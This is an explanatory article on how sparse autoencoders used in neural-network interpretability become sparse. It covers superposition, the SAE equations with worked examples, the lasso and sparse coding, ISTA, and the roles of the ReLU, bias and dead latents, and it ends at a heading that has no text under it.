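# How sparse autoencoders are made sparse: ReLU activations, centred inputs and the L1 penalty

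## What a sparse autoencoder computes and where its sparsity comes from

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that converts a list of numbers into a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then reconstructs the original from the few nonzero entries. Researchers use SAEs mainly in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. They feed the SAE the internal states of a larger model, hoping that each entry in the longer list will represent one recognisable concept. The design that became standard in 2023 uses the ReLU activation function, a subtraction that centres the input, and an L1 penalty in the training loss.

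### Activation vectors, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Image models compute one for each patch of the image. The SAE takes one of these vectors at a time as input.

In many layers each position in the vector belongs to one neuron, but reading the vector neuron by neuron works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in the vision network Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers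 call such neurons polysemantic.

Most SAE work starts from an explanation by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, as a direction in the space of activation vectors. Each vector is then a weighted sum of the features present. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, because directions that aren't quite perpendicular overlap slightly, so each active feature looks a little like its neighbours. The interference stays low only if few features are active at once.

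For example, suppose five features have directions of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon in a plane, and we read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with its direction. If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A cut-off a little above 0.31 removes all the interference. If features 1 and 3 are both on at strength 1, their sum points along feature 2, which reads 0.62 although it is absent, while features 1 and 3 read only 0.19 each. Any cut-off low enough to keep features 1 and 3 therefore also keeps feature 2.

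Elhage and colleagues found this pentagon by experiment. They trained a small ReLU network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and varied how often each feature occurred. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, where each feature is absent four times in five, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the pentagon. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) have since proved upper and lower bounds on the error of such networks in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*. The bounds confirm some of these findings and are tightest when features are very rare.

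It is less certain how far this carries over to large models. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues ruled out superposition by training networks in which only one neuron was active at a time, and the neurons still responded to mixtures of features. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so ordinary language-model training favours the polysemantic neuron. After this result, the group gave up on building models with monosemantic neurons and concentrated on decomposing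 existing models.

### Why the longer code must be sparse

If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, a code with one entry per feature must be longer than the activation vector. Such a code is called overcomplete. The SAE's output layer holds a dictionary, which is a set of directions, and the code holds the weights for summing those directions to rebuild the input.

Length alone achieves nothing. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) points out that an autoencoder with more hidden units than inputs can simply duplicate its input, with perfect reconstruction and no insight gained. A ReLU, the function max(0, z), does not prevent this. For any number z,

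ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z,

so an SAE can assign two hidden units to each input dimension, one for positive values and one for negative, and copy every vector exactly. Half of its units are then zero on a typical input, yet the code is the old neuron-by-neuron list in another format.

A second difficulty is that, with more dictionary directions than dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights can add up to the same vector, and accurate reconstruction gives no reason to choose one over another. Requiring that few weights be non-zero can single out an answer. The same problem arises in compressed sensing, the recovery of a sparse signal from too few measurements. Solving it exactly is NP-hard (no known method solves every case efficiently), and an SAE only approximates the solution, in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues saw this weakness as partly an advantage, because a more powerful algorithm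 might recover features that the language model itself cannot read from its activations, whereas an SAE has about the same power as one of the model's own layers. They also needed a method that could handle billions of activation vectors.

### The equations

In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, the SAE computes a code f and a reconstruction x̂, and training minimises the average of a loss over many activation vectors:

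f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the activation vector, with n entries.
- b_d is the pre-encoder bias, a learned vector of n entries. The SAE subtracts it from the input and adds it back to the output.
- W_e is the encoder matrix, with m rows of n numbers, where m is usually much larger than n. Each row is the direction along which one latent measures the input.
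- b_e is the encoder bias, one learned number per latent.
- f is the code, with m entries. Each entry is a latent, and its value before the ReLU is its pre-activation.
- W_d is the decoder matrix. Its m columns are the dictionary directions, each of length 1.
- λ is the L1 coefficient, which the researcher sets before training.

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of squared differences between input and reconstruction, and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries. Published values of λ are not always comparable, because Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the vector's entries but sum the L1 term.

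Many papers call latents features, but it is useful to distinguish the two. A latent is a unit in the SAE, while a feature is something researchers suppose the larger model contains. A latent may or may not match a feature.

Fixing the length of the decoder columns prevents training from lowering the L1 term without making the code sparser. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem. If the length weren't fixed, training could halve every entry of the code and double every column of W_d, which would halve the L1 term but leave the reconstruction and the set of active latents unchanged.

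Three choices in these equations affect sparsity. The ReLU sets every negative pre-activation to exactly zero. Subtracting b_d measures each input from a central point of the data instead of from the origin. The L1 penalty grows in proportion to the total activation, which drives weakly useful latents to zero. The ReLU alone does not make zeros common. As *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains, it leaves small positive values in place, and these can still add up to a dense code.

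The role of b_d is harder to see from the formula. Multiplying out the bracket gives

W_e(x − b_d) + b_e = W_e x + (b_e − W_e b_d),

so an encoder without the subtraction can compute exactly the same code if its bias takes the value in the right-hand bracket. Any benefit of centring must therefore come from how training proceeds, since the set of codes the encoder can express does not change. Authors differ on whether to write the subtraction at all. Shu and colleagues leave it out, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) prints the 2023 encoder unchanged, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses separate vectors for the subtraction at the input and the addition at the output.

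### A forward pass by hand

Suppose an SAE has two input dimensions and four latents, with b_d = (1, 3), every encoder bias equal to −0.5, and λ = 1. For the input x = (3, 4), the centred input is x − b_d = (2, 1). Each pre-activation is the dot product of (2, 1) with a row of W_e, minus 0.5.

| Latent | Row of W_e | Column of W_d | Pre-activation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
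| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | −0.1 | 0 |

The code is f = (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Two latents are active, so L0, the number of non-zero entries, is 2. The L1 term is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The decoder adds 1.5 times its first column to 0.5 times its second, which gives (1.5, 0.5). Adding b_d then gives x̂ = (2.5, 3.5). Each coordinate is 0.5 too low, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the loss is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5.

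The code (2, 1, 0, 0) would rebuild the input perfectly, but its loss is 0 + 3 = 3. Because of the penalty, the smaller, less accurate values have a lower loss, an effect known as shrinkage. The code (0, 2.5, 0, 2.5) would also rebuild the input perfectly using two latents, so it has the same L0 as (2, 1, 0, 0), but its L1 term is 5 instead of 3.

Latent 4's encoder row differs from its decoder column. The column lies fairly close to latent 1's column, and the row tilts further away from it. If the row equalled the column, latent 4 would fire at 0.5 on this input, raising the squared error to 0.65 and L0 to 3. Bricken and colleagues saw the same kind of tilt in trained SAEs, where latents with similar dictionary directions had encoder rows offset in ways that reduce crosstalk. For this reason, they learned the encoder and decoder matrices independently.

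### Measures of a trained SAE

For a dataset, L0 is the average number of non-zero latents per input. It is the usual measure of sparsity, but gradient descent cannot minimise it directly because a count is not differentiable, so training uses the L1 term instead. The reconstruction error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖².

A small error in the vector may still do large damage to the language model's predictions, or almost none. Loss recovered measures this effect. The researcher runs the language model with x̂ in place of x and records its average next-token loss, CE_SAE. Two more runs give the loss with the true activations, CE_true, and the loss with the activations replaced by zeros, CE_zero. Then

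loss recovered = 1 − (CE_SAE − CE_true) / (CE_zero − CE_true).

With hypothetical losses of 3.2, 3.0 and 5.0, the result is 1 − 0.2/2.0, or 90%. The main SAE of Bricken and colleagues, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They advise treating such figures with considerable scepticism, because they expect a long tail of rare features in which each further gain takes more latents than the last. The result also depends on the baseline, so even a mediocre reconstruction scores well if zeroing the layer greatly raises the loss.

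A dead latent is one that never fires on any input. In practice, researchers test this on a large sample. For example, 168 of those 4,096 latents stayed at zero across 100 million examples. The ReLU is flat below zero, so a latent whose pre-activation is always negative passes no gradient back to its encoder weights. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such latents as stuck, since ordinary training cannot move them.

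### Few latents per input, few inputs per latent

L0 is the number of latents that are on for one input. "Sparse" can mean that this number is low, or that each latent is on for few inputs. *Sparse Filtering*, by Ngiam, Koh and colleagues, distinguishes the two using a table with a row for every latent and a column for every input. Population sparsity means that each column has few non-zero entries, and lifetime sparsity means that each row does.

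The two have the same average. If latent i fires on a fraction p_i of inputs, L0 is the sum of all the p_i. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, each latent therefore fires on about 0.3% of inputs on average. But the same L0 could come from 50 latents that fire on every input and 16,334 that never fire. The L1 penalty over the whole dataset is the sum of every entry in the table, so it does not favour an even spread over a lopsided one. Ngiam and colleagues guarded against lopsided codes by also requiring every latent to have about the same mean squared activity, but the 2023 loss has no such term.

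In real SAEs, some latents fire much more often than others. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, in SAEs trained on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. To test whether training had produced these latents by accident, they erased the directions the latents span from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. Very few frequent latents came back. Erasing the directions of an equal number of rarer latents had no comparable effect, which suggests that the frequent ones reflect something in the model's activations. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant at every token. Many frequent latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Each pair is another case of ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), in which two latents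 together copy the input's position along a single line.

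## The L1 penalty before neural interpretability: sparse coding and the lasso

The L1 term in the SAE loss comes from work in the 1990s, when researchers in neuroscience, statistics and signal processing each developed a version of it. Their mathematics explains much of what the penalty does in an SAE.

### Images, regressions and waveforms

Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small edges at particular positions and angles. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested the idea that such cells form a sparse code for natural scenes. They described an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions, small image patterns that correspond to an SAE's dictionary directions. For each patch, they searched for the weights a_i that minimised

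squared reconstruction error + λ Σ S(a_i/σ),

where σ is a scaling constant and S is a function that grows with the size of the weight. They then adjusted the basis functions slightly to lower the same cost, averaged over many patches, and repeated the cycle. After about 400,000 presentations of patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, most of the 192 basis functions had turned into localised, edge-like patterns similar to those that drive the cortical cells. This method is called sparse coding. It has no encoder, so every new patch needs its own search for weights.

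Olshausen and Field tried −exp(−x²), log(1 + x²) and |x| (the L1 penalty) as choices of S. All three gave similar results, and the patterns they published came from log(1 + x²). The method also works when the basis functions overlap and outnumber the dimensions of the input, a case that *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) covers in more detail.

In statistics, the L1 penalty offered a more stable way to select predictors in regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of predictors. Ordinary least squares usually gives every predictor a non-zero weight. Statisticians could keep only the best subset of predictors, but a small change in the data might change which ones they kept. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, is stable but removes no predictors. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani,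 1996) proposed limiting the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and named the method the lasso, for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator".

Tibshirani tried the lasso on data from prostate cancer patients, using eight clinical measures to predict the level of a protein in the blood. The lasso set five weights to exactly zero and kept cancer volume, prostate weight and invasion of the seminal vesicles, with weights of 0.56, 0.10 and 0.16. Best subset selection kept the same three measures but gave them larger weights of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.28.

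An SAE's loss for a single input has the same form as the lasso loss. The activation vector replaces the quantity to predict, the dictionary directions replace the predictors, and the code replaces the regression weights. Each activation vector is the target of a separate regression on the same predictors.

In *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, first published in 1998, Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) wanted to write a signal, such as a short stretch of speech, as a sum of waveforms from an overcomplete dictionary. The existing method of frames picks the exact decomposition with the smallest sum of squared weights. When they gave it a signal consisting of one waveform from the dictionary, it spread the signal over many, because every waveform that overlaps the signal usually receives some weight. Their method, basis pursuit, picks the exact decomposition with the smallest sum of absolute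 weights. For noisy signals, they traded this sum off against the squared error, which gives the lasso's objective again.

Basis pursuit was practical because it is a linear program, and good solvers for linear programs already existed. The programs were large, though. A signal of 8,192 samples with a dictionary of wavelet packets led to 212,992 unknowns.

### Why not count the non-zeros?

The direct way to find a code with few non-zero entries is to minimise L0. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) describes this as trying each small set of directions and checking whether it can rebuild the input. With 4,096 directions, there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ sets of ten to check.

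Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard because a fast way to do it would also be a fast way to solve exact cover, a puzzle that is NP-hard. The puzzle starts with 3k objects and a list of groups of three, and the task is to find k groups that together contain every object once. Each group becomes a dictionary direction, with a 1 for each of its objects and 0 elsewhere, and the code must rebuild the vector of all ones. Each direction fills only three entries, so k directions can fill all 3k only if their groups don't overlap. The weights in the solution are all 1, so the problem is still NP-hard when the code can't be negative, as in an SAE. *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* (2019) includes a proof for the non-negative case.

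The usual way round this is to replace the count of non-zeros with the sum Σ|f_i|^p, which approaches that count as p falls to 0. The sum produces exact zeros only if p is at most 1 and is convex only if p is at least 1, so p = 1 is the only choice with both properties, as Ryan Tibshirani and Larry Wasserman point out in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*. Every local minimum of a convex cost is also a global minimum, so a method that keeps reducing the cost approaches the lowest value. The cost is convex in the code when the dictionary is fixed, but learning the dictionary at the same time, as sparse coding and SAEs do, makes the whole problem non-convex.

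Unlike L0, L1 depends on the lengths of the dictionary directions, so SAE training fixes the decoder columns at length 1. Bruckstein and colleagues likewise recommend rescaling the columns, or weighting the penalty to compensate.

### The solution for one latent

Suppose the dictionary has a single direction of length 1, and let a be the dot product of the centred input with that direction. Apart from a constant, the loss is

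(a − f)² + λf, with f ≥ 0.

Its slope with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at f = a − λ/2. If a is less than λ/2, that value is negative and not allowed. The slope is then positive for every f ≥ 0, so the lowest loss is at f = 0. Both cases fit in one formula:

f = max(0, a − λ/2).

This operation is called soft thresholding. Many texts, including Tibshirani and Wasserman's, multiply the squared error by ½, which makes the threshold λ instead of λ/2.

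The exact zeros come from the slope of the loss at f = 0, which is −2a + λ. Moving f away from zero reduces the squared error at a rate of 2a and adds to the penalty at a rate of λ, however small the move. If 2a is less than λ, any move increases the loss.

A squared penalty, λf², instead shrinks every positive value without setting any to zero. The slope of the penalty is 2λf, which is zero at f = 0, so the total slope there is −2a. For any positive a, however small, a slightly positive f therefore gives a lower loss than zero does. The solution is f = a/(1 + λ).

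By the same test, Olshausen and Field's penalties −exp(−x²) and log(1 + x²) will not normally produce weights of exactly zero, because both are flat at zero. In the published experiment, the weights were sparse in the looser sense that most were close to zero and a few were large. Olshausen and Field measured this by kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. The kurtosis was 7 with random basis functions and 20 with the learned ones.

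### Four latents at right angles

If all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the squared error splits into a separate term (a_i − f_i)² for each latent, so the one-latent solution applies to each. As an example, we can use the dot products a = (2, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5) with λ = 1, again requiring f ≥ 0.

| Penalty | Rule | Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | max(0, a) | (2, 0.9, 0.3, 0) |
| L1 | max(0, a − 0.5) | (1.5, 0.4, 0, 0) |
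| Squared L2 | max(0, a)/2 | (1, 0.45, 0.15, 0) |
| L0 | a if a > 1, otherwise 0 | (2, 0, 0, 0) |

The last entry is zero in every row because the code can't be negative. The penalty itself changes the third entry, 0.3, which L1 sets to zero and the squared penalty halves. The same λ doesn't make different penalties equally strong, but the squared penalty wouldn't set this entry to zero at any finite λ.

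The L1 rule is a ReLU with an encoder bias of −λ/2. Goroshin and LeCun (2013) noted in *Saturating Auto-Encoders* that a ReLU with a bias acts as a soft threshold that passes only positive values. An SAE learns its biases and could settle on other values, but when its directions are at right angles, the ReLU with a bias of −λ/2 is the encoder that minimises its loss on every input.

The rule also makes every surviving value too small by λ/2. Because the subtraction is the same for all latents, weak ones lose proportionally more. A value of 2 falls by a quarter, and 0.9 falls by more than half. The regression coefficients in the prostate example show a similar effect. The coefficient for prostate weight, the smallest of the three under subset selection, lost the largest share. An L0 penalty instead removes values below √λ and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers later measured the shrinkage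 in trained SAEs, and it became one of the main reasons for replacing L1.

### Overlapping directions need repeated correction

An SAE usually has more directions than dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. The small SAE worked through by hand earlier shows the problem this causes. Its centred input was (2, 1), its dictionary directions were (1, 0), (0, 1), (−0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and λ was 1. The dot products of the input with these directions are (2, 1, −2, 1), and soft thresholding turns them into (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5).

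The last latent, latent 4, shouldn't be on. Its direction has a dot product of 0.8 with latent 1's, so it responds to a part of the input that latent 1 already covers. The code with the lowest loss is (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which leaves an error of (0.5, 0.5). The dot product of this error with latent 4's direction is 0.1, below the threshold of 0.5, so switching latent 4 on would raise the loss.

To find this code without knowing the answer, an algorithm has to compare latents with what the others have left over. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) does so by repeating one update:

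f ← max(0, f + 2s Dᵀ(x − Df) − sλ).

Here x is the centred input, D is the matrix of dictionary directions and s is a step size. The term x − Df is the part of the input that the current code fails to reconstruct. ISTA measures this remainder along every direction, adds a fraction of the result to the code and applies a soft threshold. Starting from a code of all zeros with s = ¼, it gives:

| Pass | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
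|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Latent 4 comes on at first, then fades as latents 1 and 2 take over its share of the input.

With s = ½ and a starting code of zero, the first pass of ISTA is max(0, Dᵀx − λ/2). This is an SAE encoder whose rows equal the dictionary directions and whose biases are all −λ/2. An SAE's encoder is therefore a single pass of ISTA, except that training can change the rows and biases. LISTA, a learned version of ISTA that Gregor and LeCun introduced in 2010, runs a small, fixed number of passes and learns the matrices used in them, as an SAE does.

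Learned encoder rows can make up for some of the missing passes. In the hand-worked SAE, the tilt of latent 4's encoder row was enough to give the right code for the input (2, 1). But the encoder gives the wrong code for the centred input (1.6, −1.2), which is direction 4 at strength 2. The code with the lowest loss is (0, 0, 0, 1.5), while the encoder produces (1.1, 0, 0, 1.42), with latent 1 on when it should be off.

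### The amortisation gap

In statistics, amortised inference means using one learned function instead of a separate optimisation for each case. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE with fewer input dimensions than features always has this gap, even when the true codes are sparse enough for an ideal method to recover them.

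The proof starts by supposing that there are N features in M dimensions, with M smaller than N, and that two or more features can be active at once. It also supposes that the encoder recovers every code exactly.

1. When only feature i is active, latent i's pre-activation must equal the feature's strength, and every other pre-activation must be zero or negative.
2. When features i and j are both active, the pre-activations are the sums of those for each feature alone, because everything before the ReLU is linear.
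3. Latent i must still equal the strength of feature i. Feature j's contribution to it, which could only be zero or negative, must therefore be exactly zero.
4. The same holds for every pair, so each feature affects only its own latent. The N features then produce N independent patterns of pre-activations.
5. The pre-activations are a linear function of a vector with M entries, so at most M of these patterns can be independent. This contradicts step 4.

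The argument leaves out biases, though O'Neill and colleagues state that the result extends to them. Its standard is also high, because one sparse code recovered inexactly is enough to create a gap. The lasso would fail this test, because any positive λ makes its values too small. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the worst case. Earlier work, which they cite, showed that a one-step encoder can find the right active latents with high probability if the codes are random and the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary. The theorem does not cover methods with several passes, such as LISTA.

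O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They scored each method by the correlation between its codes and the true ones. In one test they supplied the true dictionary, so any errors came from the encoding. An encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's encoder, and optimising the code separately for each input scored highest of all. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the rest.

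The results on a real language model were less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods, each with 16,896 latents, on 768-entry activation vectors from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o describe each latent and then test how well the description predicted where the latent fires, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Method | Reconstruction error | L0 | Median interpretability |
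|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps per batch | 0.070 | 18.6 | about 0.6 |

Sparse coding had the highest error, but at about half the SAE's L0, so their errors aren't directly comparable. Its L0 also depends on treating values below 0.00001 as zero, since none of its values was exactly zero. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that poor tuning hurt sparse coding's results. The encoder with a hidden layer had a lower error than the SAE while using fewer active latents, and its latents were easier to describe. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't require a simple encoder. Bricken and colleagues had worried that a stronger encoder might find features the language model can't itself access. The result only partly addresses that worry, because a latent can be easy to describe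 and still play no part in the model's computation.

### When L1 finds the true code

Even a perfect solver finds only the code with the lowest L1 cost, which may differ from the sparsest code or the true one. The best-known guarantee depends on the dictionary's mutual coherence, μ. For directions of length 1, this is the largest absolute dot product between any two of them. Bruckstein and colleagues give the theorem: if some code rebuilds the input exactly and has fewer than

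½(1 + 1/μ)

non-zero entries, it is the only sparsest code and also the only one with the smallest L1 sum. Basis pursuit will therefore find it. If μ is 0.1, the limit is 5.5, so any code with up to five non-zeros is safe. In the four-latent example μ is 0.8 and the limit is 1.125, which covers only a single active latent.

The theorem gives little assurance for SAEs. Any m directions in n dimensions have a coherence of at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). For the GPT-2 dictionaries above, this minimum is about 0.035, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active latents, fewer than the roughly 36 that the SAE used.

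The bound is conservative because it must hold for the worst combination of directions. Results from compressed sensing allow more active features when the dictionary behaves like a random one. As O'Neill and colleagues summarise these results, the number of dimensions must exceed a constant times K log(N/K), where K is the number of active features and N is the total. With 36 of 16,896 features active, K log(N/K) is about 220, and GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions. Recovery is plausible if the constant is below about 3.5 and the directions are as well spread as random ones. A learned dictionary may not meet the second condition, since related features often have similar directions.

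Noise adds further requirements. Tibshirani and Wasserman list three under which the lasso selects the right predictors with a probability approaching 1, provided λ is well chosen. In terms of an SAE, they are:

- No inactive direction can be too close to a combination of the active ones.
- The active directions can't be nearly redundant with each other.
- Every active feature must be strong enough compared with λ. The one-latent solution shows why, since it sets anything below λ/2 to zero.

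Tibshirani and Wasserman consider these assumptions hard to believe for real data. The assumptions also treat the predictors as given, whereas an SAE has to learn its dictionary from the same activation vectors it encodes. Even a code that meets every condition can therefore be poor if the learned directions are poor.

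## How a ReLU and its bias produce exact zeros

The lasso can set a weight to exactly zero, but most early sparse autoencoders could not produce exact zeros in their codes because their hidden units could not output zero. Researchers began training these autoencoders around 2007, often to build deep networks one layer at a time.

### Sparse codes without zeros

The usual activation function was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At z = −5 it gives 0.0067, and no finite z gives 0. Sparsity therefore meant that a unit's output was low on average. *Representation Learning* describes several ways to achieve this:

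- Some researchers penalised the encoder biases, which made them more negative. The review counts *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* (Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, 2007) among these methods. The danger is that the weights can compensate for the bias, which could make the optimisation harder.
- Others penalised the outputs directly. The Student-t penalty, log(1 + h²) for a unit with output h, is one of the functions that Olshausen and Field had tried in sparse coding.
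- Others set a target for each unit's average output, such as 0.05.

For the target, the review leans towards a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If ρ is the target and q is the unit's average output over the data, the penalty is

ρ ln(ρ/q) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − q)).

With ρ = 0.05, this penalty is 0 at q = 0.05, about 0.02 at q = 0.1 and 0.49 at q = 0.5. Unlike an L1 penalty, it discourages units that never respond, because it grows without limit as q approaches 0. But a unit that outputs 0.05 on every input meets the target just as well as one that outputs 1 on a twentieth of inputs and almost 0 on the rest.

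The review remarks that the L1 penalty seems the most natural choice, given its use in sparse coding, yet few papers on sparse autoencoders used it. Nobody had clearly compared the alternatives. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* that the KL penalty is closely related to L1. With ρ = 0, it reduces to −ln(1 − q), which is roughly q when q is small. Summed over the units, this is approximately the L1 penalty averaged over the data. The larger change came from the activation function.

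### What the ReLU changed

In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) argued for replacing the sigmoid with the ReLU. They noted that earlier sparse networks produced small but non-zero values, whereas a ReLU produces exact zeros. In a ReLU network with random starting weights, about half the hidden values are zero before training.

Glorot and colleagues used image classifiers in their main experiments, most of them with three hidden layers of 1,000 units. They trained these networks with an L1 penalty on the hidden values, using a coefficient of 0.001. After training, 83.4% of the hidden values were zero on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and between 68% and 74% were zero on three other image sets. They also trained 200 networks on MNIST with L1 coefficients from 0 to 0.01, and accuracy did not drop until about 85% of the values were zero.

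The share of zeros was lower on restaurant reviews. A network with one hidden layer had only 28.9% zeros, despite an L1 penalty and an input in which 99.4% of the entries were zero. A network with three had 53.9%. All these figures are far below the 99.8% zeros of the GPT-2 SAE in the previous section, which had about 36 active latents out of 16,896.

A ReLU also makes the code non-negative. This suits a code whose entries represent how strongly a concept is present, since that strength can't fall below zero.

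ReLUs were slow to become common in autoencoders. *A practical tutorial on autoencoders for nonlinear feature fusion* (Charte, Charte and colleagues, 2018) still described sigmoids as the most common choice and warned that ReLUs tend to degrade performance, because they discard negative values that the decoder may need. Glorot and colleagues had found that when an output unit with a ReLU gives zero for a nonzero target, no gradient passes back to correct it. An SAE avoids this problem because its output layer is linear. Discarding negative values also does less harm in an SAE, because it has many more latents than input dimensions.

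### How far the bias must fall

The half of values that are zero at the start of training follows from a simple calculation. Suppose a latent's pre-activation has a Gaussian distribution over the data, with mean m and standard deviation s. The latent fires when the pre-activation is above zero, which happens on a fraction Φ(m/s) of inputs, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For an SAE with 8,192 such latents, this gives:

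| Mean pre-activation | Inputs on which a latent fires | Average number of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4,096 |
| −s | 15.9% | 1,300 |
| −2s | 2.3% | 186 |
| −2.5s | 0.62% | 51 |
| −3s | 0.13% | 11 |

If the input has a mean of zero, m is the latent's encoder bias. An off-centre input also shifts m, and this alone can stop a latent from firing. Real pre-activations are not exactly Gaussian, because a latent that matches a rare feature has a small group of unusually high values. But on the many inputs without the feature, the pre-activation is mostly interference from other features, and if that interference centres on zero, the latent still fires about half the time. The bias therefore has to be a few standard deviations below zero for the code to be as sparse as SAE users want.

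The L1 penalty pushes it there. In the SAE loss, the slope with respect to the bias of latent i, for a single input, is

λ − 2d_i · (x − x̂) if the latent is on, and 0 if it is off,

where d_i is the latent's dictionary direction. The λ comes from the penalty and always favours a lower bias. The other term comes from the reconstruction error, and favours a higher bias when the missing part of the input points along d_i. Training balances the two when d_i · (x − x̂), averaged over the inputs on which the latent fires, equals λ/2. This is the same amount that soft thresholding subtracts in the one-latent lasso.

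### Silent latents receive no gradient

When a latent is off, the ReLU's slope is zero, and so are the gradients for the latent's encoder row and decoder column. Most latents fire on other inputs and get gradients from those, but a dead latent never fires, so it gets none. Only a change in b_d, which all latents share, can still alter its pre-activation. A sigmoid unit would have a very small gradient instead of one that is exactly zero.

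To test whether these blocked gradients hurt training, Glorot and colleagues compared the ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + e^z), a smooth version of the ReLU that always passes some gradient but never outputs zero. Without pre-training, the ReLU networks made fewer errors than the softplus networks on all four image sets. On one set, they also tried functions part-way between the two, and the error fell steadily from 17.68% with softplus to 16.40% with the ReLU. They suggest that zeros do no damage as long as the gradient can pass through some units in every layer.

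This is reassuring about classifiers, which are judged by the accuracy of the whole network. A layer of 1,000 units may classify well even if many of them always output zero. In an SAE, however, each latent that always outputs zero has a dictionary direction that takes up memory and compute but is never used.

Goroshin and LeCun faced this problem in autoencoders, where a large penalty from the start would have left many encoder rows near their random starting values. They began with no penalty and raised its coefficient to 1 in steps of 0.1, training for 30 passes through the data at each step, so that the rows could align with the data before the penalty began to switch latents off.

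Arpit and colleagues measured when dead units appear in denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a clean input from a noisy copy. With encoder rows of fixed length, the number of dead units began to rise only after the average unit's firing rate had fallen to about 5% of inputs, or about 50 of every 1,000 units active at a time. SAEs aim for a much lower percentage, so the experiment gives little reason to expect them to avoid dead units.

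### Could an encoder do without a bias?

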